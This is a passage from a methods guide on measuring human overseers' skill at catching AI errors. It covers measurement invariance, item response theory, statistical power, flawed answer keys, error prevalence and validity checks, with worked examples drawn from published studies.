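The anchors have not changed, so the model attributes their shift of 0.5 to skill. People with a skill of 0.5 catch half of the newer AI's errors, so those errors must have a difficulty of 0.5. The calculation uses log-odds because percentage points could give the false impression that the course helped most with errors of medium difficulty. In the table, the gains on the anchors range from 8.7 to 12.2 percentage points.

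Comparing anchors can also show that one of them is faulty. If the catch rate on the hard anchor had jumped to 62%, its log-odds would have risen by 1.5 while those of the other two rose by 0.5, perhaps because the course included a very similar example. The experimenter can drop that anchor and keep the others, because a common scale does not require every item to be invariant. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) made this point about partial invariance in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, which examined whether mood ratings from Minnesota and China were comparable.

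A change that affects all the anchors equally is harder to detect. If a warning on the screen made people reject more outputs of every kind, the catch rate would rise on every faulty anchor, just as it would if they had become more skilled. The anchors should therefore include correct outputs, which are also needed to calculate d' and c.

### What breaks invariance in oversight experiments

A score can change meaning when the AI model changes, and adjusting for the model's accuracy does not solve the problem. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate on average. People using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people using Llama, or 5 points if they had first tried the question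 themselves.

Chang and colleagues found that, question by question, a model's own accuracy correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of the people using it. If the two had differed only by chance, the correlation would have been at least 0.88. People introduced ambiguity that is absent when a model gets the full question, but they also sometimes recognised the model's mistakes. An experimenter therefore can't use a benchmark score to determine how hard a new model's errors are for people to catch.

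The mix of errors can change even if the AI stays the same, and this distorts catch rates just as it distorts d'. In the Rasch model, if easy errors have a difficulty of −1 and hard ones a difficulty of 1, raising the share of hard errors from 50% to 90% lowers the catch rate of a person with a skill of 0 from 50% to 31.5%. Their skill would have to rise by 0.84 to bring the catch rate back to 50%. Training can also change the mix when a score uses only disagreement trials.

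Sühr and colleagues describe a similar problem with MMLU, a benchmark for AI models that has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. A simple average gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, though there is no reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence. A catch rate likewise weights each kind of error by how often it happens to appear in the experiment.

An explanation can change which ability a trial measures. An overseer who doubts an AI's answer to a mathematics problem normally has to solve the problem. If the AI shows its steps, the overseer can instead look for a faulty one, which may depend more on careful reading and less on mathematics. The score's loading on mathematical skill would then be lower with the explanation than without it, and the two conditions would measure partly different abilities.

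Response times can also mean different things in different conditions. Wang and colleagues note that researchers treat processing speed as a sign of intelligence in people, while smaller AI models usually run faster without being more intelligent. In an oversight experiment, a quick decision may indicate expertise when participants have only an answer to judge, but carelessness when they also have an explanation to read.

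Ratings are vulnerable to this problem because people can apply the same scale differently. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions and estimated how many another person or an AI system had answered correctly. The researchers chose AI systems and people with similar accuracy. Participants who got no feedback thought the AI had answered 3.0 more questions correctly than they had themselves, compared with 0.8 more for another person. Even after 16 sets with feedback, participants estimated that the more accurate AI systems had answered about 0.6 more questions correctly than similarly accurate people.

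This matters for questionnaires that compare human and AI partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two rating scales, one for how cooperative an AI partner seems and one for the sense of being a team. It adapts both for human partners by replacing the references to an AI. Equal scores on the human and AI versions of the cooperativeness scale indicate that the partners seemed equally cooperative only if the two versions have the same loadings and intercepts.

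People may also redefine a scale as they learn. Suppose a course shows overseers how many errors they used to miss. Someone who rated their checking 4 out of 5 when they only skimmed documents may give the same rating now that they read every line. Their self-rating would stay the same even though their checking had improved a great deal.

### Testing for invariance

An experimenter can test for invariance in six steps.

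1. Save a set of right and wrong AI outputs to use as anchors in every condition. They should cover the relevant kinds of error and a range of difficulty, and look the same to participants as the other outputs.
2. Assign people to conditions at random, and record every judgement, not just each person's total.
3. Fit the same model in each condition, and check that the items reflect the same skill or skills.
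4. Force the loadings to be equal across conditions, and see whether the model fits the data noticeably worse. The Rasch model assumes equal loadings, so right/wrong items need a model that estimates a separate loading for each.
5. Force the anchors' intercepts to be equal as well, or their difficulties for right/wrong items, and check the fit again.
6. If the fit gets worse, find the anchors responsible, let their parameters differ between conditions, and estimate skill from the rest. Repeat the analysis with different anchors left out to see how much the answer depends on the choice.

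The threshold for a noticeably worse fit is partly a matter of convention. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* accepts equal loadings or intercepts if the comparative fit index falls by no more than 0.010 and the root mean square error of approximation rises by no more than 0.015, but notes that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or cut-offs. To find the items that worsen the fit, researchers often use modification indices, one of several methods Cheung (2025) lists. These estimate how much the fit would improve if a particular parameter could differ between groups.

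The search can go wrong if most of the anchors have shifted together. Suppose a new interface makes seven of ten anchors easier by the same amount. The three unchanged anchors may then appear as outliers in the statistics, and an experimenter who drops them will mistake the effect of the interface for skill. To avoid this, the experimenter should decide before looking at the data which anchors the new condition is least likely to affect.

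These tests need more people than many oversight experiments have. Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 and each person judges ten anchors of moderate difficulty. By a rough calculation, an experiment needs about 95 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 in average skill. It needs about 310 per condition to detect that one anchor has shifted by 0.5 relative to the others, and about 80 to detect a shift of 1.

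Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment had 36 participants. With 18 people in each of two conditions, a test of a single anchor would miss a shift of about 1.5 logits half of the time, and that shift is enough to raise a catch rate from 50% to about 80%. Finding no violation of invariance in a small experiment is therefore only weak evidence that invariance holds. Jiang (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warns of a similar problem when the test-takers are AI models, since latent trait models can be misleading when few AI models are tested.

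### Solo and collaborative ability

Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used item response theory to study whether people draw on the same ability when they work alone and when they work with an AI. Their 667 participants solved reasoning problems with and without help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. The statistical model allowed for the difficulty of each problem and gave every person two parameters, one for solo ability and one for collaborative ability. Help from GPT-4o improved performance by 29 percentage points, and help from Llama by 23. (Chang and colleagues used the same two models and similar subjects, so the two studies may share data and shouldn't count as independent evidence.)

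A later paper, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), summarises the evidence that solo and collaborative ability differ. The difference in expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts new data, was 50.9 in favour of separate abilities, about five times its standard error of 10.2. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, also predicted collaborative ability but not solo ability.

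Collaborative ability seems to involve more than copying the AI's answers. People improved even on problems the AI could not solve alone, and those who gained more on these problems also tended to gain more on problems the AI could solve (correlation 0.80, interval 0.53 to 0.96).

These results suggest that configural invariance fails between solo and assisted work. If the AI had only made every problem easier, a single ability per person would have predicted both sets of answers. An experimenter therefore shouldn't subtract solo accuracy from joint accuracy and call the difference a gain in skill. Within assisted work, however, letting the effect of difficulty vary from person to person did not improve the predictions, so a single number may describe someone's collaborative ability on both easy and hard problems.

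It is less clear whether that number means the same thing with different AIs. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that data with a single AI partner can't identify effects specific to a pairing of person and AI. Someone might work well with Llama because they are good at spotting its frequent mistakes, a skill that would matter less with GPT-4o. To find out, experimenters would need to have people work with both AIs and test whether the problems used with both function the same way with each.

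Collaborative ability is also broader than overseer skill. Riedl and Rosas say it includes delegating, questioning the AI and relying on it to the right degree. A person could score well by writing clear prompts and still accept most of the AI's plausible errors.

### When the aid is supposed to make errors easier to catch

Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. In oversight experiments, however, invariance can fail because an aid works. Aids are supposed to make errors easier to catch, so if highlighting suspicious passages lowers the difficulty of every error, it would be a mistake to correct the score for that.

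This objection is right about assisted performance, meaning how well people do while they have the aid. A company that plans to keep the highlighting switched on wants to know how many errors its staff will catch with it, regardless of whether the improvement comes from θ or from b. To measure that, the experimenter only needs to assign people at random and have both groups check the same outputs. But if the aid makes arithmetic errors much easier to catch and ignored instructions no easier, its overall benefit will depend on which errors the AI makes, so the experimenter should report results for the two kinds of error separately.

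The objection does not justify claiming that people have become more skilled. Under the Rasch model, an aid that lowers the difficulty of every error by 0.5 produces the same scores as one that raises everyone's skill by 0.5, and anchors can't separate the two effects if people use the aid on them too. In the table below, three interventions produce the same score in the main experiment. Everyone starts with a skill of zero, and the errors have a difficulty of zero without the aid.

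| Intervention | Effect | Catch rate in the experiment | Catch rate later, without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | b falls by 0.5 while it is on | 62.2% | 50.0% |
| Training course | θ rises by 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Highlighting that people come to depend on | b falls by 1 while it is on, θ falls by 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% |

Only a test without the aid can distinguish them. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. In their experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five rules. Participants first worked alone for about eight minutes. In the next 20 minutes, some of them could accept a small penalty to have an AI reveal the correct position of one object. Everyone then worked alone again. The AI was always right, so the experiment concerns skill at solving puzzles, not at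 catching errors.

Help changed how assisted scores related to later skill. Wu and colleagues used everyone's performance in the middle phase to predict their performance in the final one. The prediction was too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had asked for help and too low by 0.15 for people who had not. At the same middle-phase score, people who had asked for help therefore got about 0.37 fewer objects per minute correct in the final phase than those who had not. The average for people who had not asked was 3.86.

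People chose whether to ask for help, and weaker solvers may have asked more often, so this does not prove that help reduced learning. In the fairer, randomised comparison, performance improved by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without AI and by 1.32 in the group with the cheapest help, a difference that chance could easily explain (t = 1.30).

Wu and colleagues also estimated each person's underlying ability from accuracy and speed, and found an average improvement of 0.67 on a scale where initial ability has a standard deviation of about 1. Their model assumes scalar invariance over time, meaning that the loadings and intercepts were the same before and after the AI phase. They designed the puzzles to be similar in difficulty, but the model does not estimate the difficulty of each puzzle. If the final set were easier, that would account for part of the 0.67. Comparisons between the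 randomised groups would be less affected, provided that all groups faced the same puzzles. To check the overall improvement, an experimenter could give half the participants the final set first and the initial set last, so that each puzzle would serve as an anchor.

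## Noise, wrong answer keys and too few AI errors

A score can measure the same skill in every condition and still miss a change in that skill. The change may be too small to distinguish from noise, participants may encounter too few AI errors to demonstrate that skill, or the answer key used to identify AI errors may be wrong.

### How many decisions an experiment needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A test with 100 people would detect that preference more than 80% of the time, but one with 25 people would detect it only about 30% of the time.

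To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, an experimenter needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent decisions in each condition. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. Because the formula squares the difference, an effect half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

In the worked example, the training course raises joint accuracy from 82.7% to 84.1% by lowering FAR from 50% to 30%. Detecting the rise in joint accuracy takes about 11,000 decisions per condition. Detecting the fall in FAR takes about 90 disagreement trials with wrong advice per condition. These make up 7% of all trials, so the experimenter must collect about 1,300 decisions per condition to get them, an eighth of the number needed for joint accuracy. With 2,000 decisions per condition, an experiment would have a 94% chance of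 detecting the fall in FAR but only a 22% chance of detecting the rise in joint accuracy.

Card and colleagues point out that small experiments also overestimate the effects they find. With 30 disagreement trials in each, FAR has to differ by about 25 points between conditions to reach significance. If the true difference is 20 points, every significant result in the right direction will overstate it.

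### When people and questions repeat

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If each person makes m decisions, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the experimenter needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as the formula gives.

Suppose each person makes 50 decisions, of which 3.5 on average are disagreements with wrong advice. If ρ is 0.05 for joint accuracy, people's true scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 3.45. If ρ is 0.2 for FAR, the standard deviation is a little over 20 points, and the required number rises by a factor of 1.5.

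Questions repeat too, so many participants see the same AI errors. A course may help people catch some errors and not others. Suppose its effect on FAR has a standard deviation of 20 points from one AI error to the next, and 20 of the experiment's 200 questions contain AI errors. The average effect on those 20 errors will differ by chance from the average effect on all the errors the AI might make, with a standard error of 4.5 points. Recruiting more people does not reduce this uncertainty, but the experimenter can compensate for it by collecting about 65% more decisions for either score.

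| Needed per condition | Joint accuracy | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 11,000 decisions | 90 disagreement trials (1,300 decisions) |
| Allowing for differences between people | 38,000 decisions | 135 disagreement trials (1,900 decisions) |
| Allowing for differences between AI errors as well | 63,000 decisions | 220 disagreement trials (3,200 decisions) |

The last row amounts to about 1,260 people per condition for joint accuracy and 64 for FAR. With only seven different AI errors, no number of participants would give the experiment 80% power to show that the course works on the AI's errors in general.

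The correlations here are assumed, and an experimenter would have to estimate them from a pilot study or earlier data. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power by simulation, which needs no special formulas when the same people and questions appear repeatedly in the data. The experimenter generates thousands of artificial datasets with the assumed effect, runs the planned test on each and estimates power as the share of significant results.

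### Floors, ceilings and a handful of errors

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so high that they have little room to rise. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* left a set of factual questions out of its main analysis because the AI got 98.3% of them right. There were 180 test questions, so even a perfect overseer could have corrected only three errors.

Planted errors that are too obvious make it harder to detect an improvement in the catch rate. In the Rasch model, a course that raises skill by 0.5 logits lifts a catch rate of 50% to 62%, and an experiment would need about 250 trials with AI errors per condition to detect the gain. If people already catch 95% of errors, the same course raises the rate only to 96.9%, and the experiment would need about 1,700 such trials per condition.

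A floor effect is the opposite problem. The same paper included questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. Individuals answered 9.5% of these questions correctly, and the AI answered 19.3% correctly. People who know almost nothing about a subject may check an answer more carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is right. A pilot study can find errors of medium difficulty, which leave room for performance to rise or fall.

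Even when the errors are well chosen, each participant usually sees very few of them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) had 60 people in each of four conditions and gave each person 16 trials. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, wrong advice contradicted people in 13% of cases. At that rate, a person would have about two chances in 16 trials to reject wrong advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave people 30 problems with an AI that was right 71% or 64% of the time, so they saw about nine or eleven AI errors. Someone who gets 70% of problems right without help would disagree with only six to eight of those errors.

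Two trials per person could still be enough to compare groups, since 60 people would supply about 125 disagreements with wrong advice. They say very little about any one person. Psychologists express this with a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

If ρ is 0.2, as assumed above for FAR, the reliability of a person's score is 0.33 with two trials, 0.50 with four and 0.80 with sixteen. To certify individual overseers, an organisation would need far longer tests than most experiments use.

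### Differences between two noisy scores

Many oversight studies subtract one score from another, for example solo accuracy from joint accuracy, to see how much each person gained from the AI. Such differences are often less reliable than the scores they come from. If both scores have the same variance and the same reliability r, and the correlation between them is r₁₂, then

reliability of the difference = (r − r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂)

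If two scores each have a reliability of 0.80 and their correlation is 0.60, the difference between them has a reliability of 0.50. Subtraction removes what the scores have in common, which is mostly real differences between people, but the noise from both remains.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, measured this problem in seven well-known psychology tasks, which students completed twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows around it, and they are slower when those arrows point the other way. In the first group of students, response times had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted. The difference between the two, the effect psychologists care about, had a reliability of only 0.40. Another task tests whether people associate small numbers with the left and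 large ones with the right, and its effect had a reliability of 0.22.

These tasks are popular because their average effects replicate so well, but they rank individuals poorly. Hedge and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute both facts to how little people differ on these tasks. When everyone shows an effect to about the same degree, the average effect is easy to detect, but the test can't rank people consistently.

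An oversight experiment could run into the same problem. If an explanation lowered almost everyone's FAR by 15 to 25 points, the average benefit would be easy to detect. But a researcher might find no correlation between expertise and benefit, because the measured differences between people's gains would be mostly noise. Hedge and colleagues calculate that a true correlation of 0.3 shrinks to 0.18 if both measures have a reliability of 0.6, so detecting it takes 239 people instead of 84.

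However, low reliability does not by itself make a comparison of groups weak. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, resolves the paradox by separating noise from the reliability coefficient. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to noise variance, whereas the power to compare averages depends on their sum. Suppose one measure has a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4, and another has a true variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1. Their reliabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, but both have a total variance of 5, so for an effect of a given size they have the same power to detect a difference between groups. Rejecting the less reliable measure would therefore not help an experimenter find out whether an aid works on average.

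Krajcsi recommends more trials per person for either purpose, since they reduce noise. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned versions of such tasks produced reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. People can complete that many trials quickly in a task with arrows, but checking an AI agent's code that many times would take much longer.

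Counting the individuals who changed is riskier than comparing averages. Suppose every overseer has a 20% chance of catching each of four AI errors, so 41% of them catch none. If an experimenter retests those overseers with four similar errors, 59% will catch at least one, even if nobody has learned anything.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, found this kind of false improvement in tests of AI models. They evaluated the same untrained model twice, with 128 attempts at each problem. In the first evaluation, the model never solved 25 of the problems. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25, each in only one attempt. Xu and colleagues therefore measure how much each statistic changes when the model has not changed. The equivalent for a training course is a control group that takes both tests without taking the course.

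### Errors in the answer key

The calculations so far assume that the experimenter knows which AI outputs are wrong. Suppose an experiment has 1,000 items with two answer options, the AI is wrong on 50 of them, and 3% of the entries in the answer key are wrong at random. On average, 48.5 of the 50 real errors are still scored as wrong, and so are 28.5 of the 950 correct answers. About 77 AI answers are therefore scored as wrong, and more than a third of them are correct.

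An overseer who catches 80% of the real errors and rejects nothing else will reject 38.8 of those 77 answers, so their catch rate will appear to be 50%. A perfect overseer would appear to catch 63%.

Random mistakes in the key also hide differences between conditions. If a course raises the true catch rate from 80% to 90%, the apparent rate rises from about 50% to 57%. To detect the improvement, an experiment would need about 200 trials with AI errors per condition if the key were perfect, but with this key it needs about 980 trials per condition that are scored as AI errors.

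The problem grows as AI improves. If the AI makes only 10 errors in 1,000 answers, about 39 answers will look wrong, but only a quarter of those will be real errors. An overseer who catches 80% of the real errors will then appear to catch 20%.

Some mistakes in an answer key are systematic. *Under-reliance or misalignment?* (Guerdan, Holstein and Wu, 2022) describes keys that record something other than what the overseer is trying to judge. One tool for child welfare workers predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, because records include foster care placements but often miss abuse itself. Social workers said they sometimes overrode the tool because they were judging whether the child was in danger now. If a researcher scores those decisions against foster care records, a sound override can count as under-reliance.

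The original decision-makers also affected what the records contain. Courts can observe reoffending only among defendants whom a judge released. A family that social workers investigate may get help that prevents abuse, and the decision to investigate then looks like a false alarm.

An AI trained on such records can share the key's mistakes. If the key contains the same wrong answer as the AI on 30 of the AI's 50 errors, only the other 20 are scored as errors. An overseer who catches 80% of the errors in each group gets credit for 16 catches, and the other 24 count as rejections of good advice. Random mistakes in the key make the AI look less accurate than it is, but shared mistakes make it look more accurate and make the overseer look too quick to reject its advice.

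*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reviewed experiments on human-AI decision-making and found that only a small fraction examined such problems. Many laboratory tasks avoid them by asking about facts, such as the nutritional content of a meal. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but they may not carry over to work where the right answer is disputed.

Experimenters can reduce mistakes in a key by asking experts to recheck every item where the AI's answer disagrees with it, which in the example means 77 items instead of 1,000. The experts should also recheck items where the AI's answer matches the key but many overseers rejected it, since the AI and the key may both be wrong. The experts should not see which answer came from the AI.

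Asking more people to label each item is a less dependable remedy. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items contained one, and combining more people's judgements did not lower the miss rate. If each labeller has a 55% chance of missing a target, a majority vote of five labellers will miss it 59% of the time.

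### Reporting a null result

A p-value alone can't show whether an aid does nothing useful or the experiment was too noisy to tell. Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect doesn't help either, and Card and colleagues advise against it. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows the range of effects compatible with the data.

For example, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found a 5.3-point gain on items where the AI was wrong. The gain was not statistically significant, but its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3 to +14 points, so a substantial benefit remains possible.

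Before calling an effect too small to matter, the experimenter has to decide what size would matter. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) offers a useful way to do this, the break-even defect cost. This is the number of minutes a missed error must take to fix for a trade between time and quality to be worthwhile. Suppose an aid adds one minute to each decision and lowers FAR by 10 points. In the worked example, it would stop seven wrong answers per 1,000 decisions, which is about 143 added minutes for each one stopped. If a missed error takes about that long to fix, 10 points is the smallest effect of interest.

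An equivalence test then shows whether the data rule out effects that large. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one against a benefit of 10 points or more and one against a harm of 10 points or more. Both tests are significant at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10.

Suppose FAR is 42% without the aid and 40% with it. With 90 independent disagreement trials per condition, the 90% interval for the improvement runs from −10 to +14 points, so the experiment has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. With 900 trials per condition, the interval runs from −2 to +6, and the experimenter can say that any effect is smaller than 10 points. If the aid has no effect, about 410 trials per condition give an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 10 points. As before, more trials are needed when people or questions repeat.

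The margin for treating two results as practically equivalent must suit the score being compared. Berger and colleagues used a margin of one percentage point in joint accuracy when they compared ways of combining human and AI judgements. That is sensible if the aim is more right answers. But with an AI that is right 95% of the time, the training course would add only 0.7 points, so by that margin it would count as making no practical difference, even though it prevents two-fifths of the errors that overseers used to accept.

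### Choosing how often the AI is wrong

The simplest way to gain statistical power is to show people more AI errors. If the AI in the worked example is wrong on 50% of trials instead of 10%, wrong advice contradicts the person on 35% of trials instead of 7%. The experimenter can then collect 90 such trials from about 260 decisions instead of 1,300.

People adjust to how common errors are. Psychologists have studied this most closely in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

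*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations in response bias. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report larger shifts. People's ability to tell targets from other items barely changed (a difference of 0.13, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.37). Telling people after every trial whether they were right increased the shift in bias.

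If the same holds for AI advice, an experiment in which half the advice is wrong will make overseers more suspicious than they would be at work. Their catch rate will then be too high and their c will be misleading, but a comparison of d' between conditions may still be sound. This is an inference from visual search, and checking an AI's reasoning differs from looking for a weapon in a bag, particularly because overseers can decide how long to spend on each output.

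Lijo's model of checking shows how much that decision could matter. It assumes that the chance of having missed an error falls exponentially with checking time, and that people check for as long as it is worth their while. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes and missing it costs c minutes, the best checking time for an AI with error rate q is

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

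Below q†, checking is not worth the time. In his example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results for the same person.

| AI error rate | Minutes spent checking | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 98% |
| 10% | 12 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% |

The person is equally good at finding errors in every row. An experimenter who tested them with an AI that was wrong 50% of the time would report near-perfect oversight, although the same person would sensibly let most errors through if the AI were wrong 1% of the time. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers. They checked more when he told them that errors were more common, but they switched abruptly between checking almost nothing and checking almost everything. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a related result by Bastani and Cachon, who show that keeping supervisors vigilant requires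 higher pay as AI becomes more accurate.

Planting extra errors among natural ones can also change which errors people find. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for the letter T, which appeared in 10% of displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into the 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extras, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the extra displays.

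Becker and colleagues attribute the first improvement to better sensitivity, not a change in bias, because false alarms did not increase. But false alarms were below 2.2% in every condition, so a small change in bias would have been hard to detect. Either way, an experimenter who plants arithmetic errors in an AI's reports may teach overseers to look for them, and so overestimate how many the overseers would normally catch. The result would be realistic only for a workplace that also plants errors, as airports do when they insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags.

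Researchers can collect many natural AI errors by choosing difficult cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) analysed fact-checking questions on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and reported people's accuracy separately for right and wrong AI judgements. However, this selection leaves out the confident mistakes that overseers may find hardest to catch. Researchers can also vary the error rate themselves. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* used mock AI output to control its accuracy. If an aid lowers FAR by about the same amount at error rates of 50%, 25% and 10%, it is more plausible that it would also work at 2%.

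An experimenter can also keep the error rate realistic and recruit more people. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, it takes about 12,900 decisions per condition to collect 90 cases where wrong advice contradicts a person's own answer. That is about 260 people making 50 decisions each. Most of them would never see such a case, so the experiment could not rank individuals. It could still compare the groups, and the few errors people saw would be as unexpected as they are at work.

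## How to show that a score tracks overseer skill

Even a precise score with a sound answer key may not reflect overseer skill, so researchers need to test whether it does. If the score is valid, people who are better at the work should score higher, and training that improves them should raise their scores. The score should also agree with other measures of the same skill, differ from measures of trust and confidence, and predict how well people catch AI errors they have never seen.

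### Known groups

A known-groups test compares the scores of people who should differ in skill. The catch rate in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passes a rough version of this test, because it rose with self-rated Python proficiency (rank correlation 0.34, p = 0.041). However, only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the evidence is thin at both ends of the scale. Experience with AI agents did not predict who caught defects. Perhaps using agents does not teach people to check them, or perhaps the score mostly reflects knowledge of Python.

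A better test would hold subject knowledge constant. An experimenter could recruit professional code reviewers and programmers who do equally well on a Python test but rarely review other people's code. Both groups would judge the same mix of right and wrong AI output. If the reviewers had a higher d', knowledge of Python could not explain it. The experimenter should choose the groups and predict which will score higher in advance, because experts and novices also differ in age and patience, among other things, and almost any score will differ between some pair of groups.

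Experts do not always score higher. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They scored each doctor by the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth that can become cancerous) of 5 mm or more. Before any AI was in use, doctors with at most 1,000 career examinations found such a polyp in 31.9% of examinations, compared with 28.3% for more experienced doctors.

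Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced doctors may have overestimated the size of polyps, or may have looked more carefully. The score is at fault if they overestimated size, but if they looked more carefully, the score is fine and a long career is a poor sign of skill. The detection rates alone cannot be used to determine which explanation is right, but independent measurements of the polyps would help.

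### Positive controls

A positive control is an intervention that must change the score if the score works. For example, a laboratory that tests water for lead adds a known amount of lead to one sample. If the instrument does not detect it, a reading of zero from the other samples is not evidence that they are free of lead.

In an oversight experiment, one group would work without help, another would use the aid being tested, and a third would get help that is sure to improve detection, such as an hour of practice on similar errors with feedback. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 50% without help, 48% with the aid and 25% after the practice. The drop to 25% shows that the score can register improvement, so the aid probably does little. If the rate were still 49% after the practice, we couldn't tell from the experiment whether the aid helps.

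A positive control can also rule out a score before anyone relies on it. In the worked example, the training course raised d' but left joint accuracy unchanged. An experimenter who tried that course first would learn that joint accuracy can stay the same in this task despite a real gain.

One way to test whether a score tracks overseer skill is to give some participants practice that improves their skill and check whether their scores rise. The practice should improve skill by about as much as a useful aid might. Telling participants which answers are wrong would raise almost any score, including one too crude to detect a modest gain. The experimenter also needs evidence other than the score that the practice works, or the argument is circular. For example, participants could write down what is wrong with each output, and experts could grade those explanations.

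A negative control checks that the score stays the same when skill does. If the experimenter tells participants that the AI has been doing badly lately, participants should reject more advice, but they have learned nothing about which answers are wrong. Response bias (c) should rise and d' should stay the same. A plain catch rate would fail this test because it would rise too.

### Activity, confidence and correctness

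Researchers can also check whether different measures of oversight agree. Dissanayake and colleagues measured three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident participants were that their solution met the requirements, and how thoroughly they thought they had checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to test that work, such as inspecting the code or running their own examples. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

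Participants had to get the code through a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned them that these covered only basic functionality. In one task, the agent wrote a function to total each member's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

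The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect.

| Step reached | Round 1 (36 defects) | Round 2 (35 defects) |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 |
| A check aimed at a risk in the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Defect recognised | 11 | 19 |
| Defect resolved, by any route | 10 | 18 |

A score based only on whether people checked would have shown no change between rounds, although the number of resolved defects nearly doubled. Participants' checks seem to have become more likely to expose the defect, and participants more often recognised it when they did. Four of the 15 people whose tests exposed the defect in the first round failed to recognise it, compared with one of 20 in the second. Only the increases in recognition and resolution were statistically significant, so the differences in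 the earlier steps may be due to chance.

Participants' confidence barely differed between defects they caught and defects they missed. In the first round it averaged 4.30 out of 5 on caught defects and 4.12 on missed ones. In the second round the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. On the hardest task, where one person in 12 caught the defect, average confidence was 4.08.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, at 4.14 for caught defects and 3.49 for missed ones. People gave higher ratings on tasks where they spent longer and ran more tests than they usually did. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. The rating may therefore help compare one person's tasks, but it can't be used to rank people.

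Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The extra time doesn't necessarily mean they took more care, because someone who finds a defect also has to repair it.

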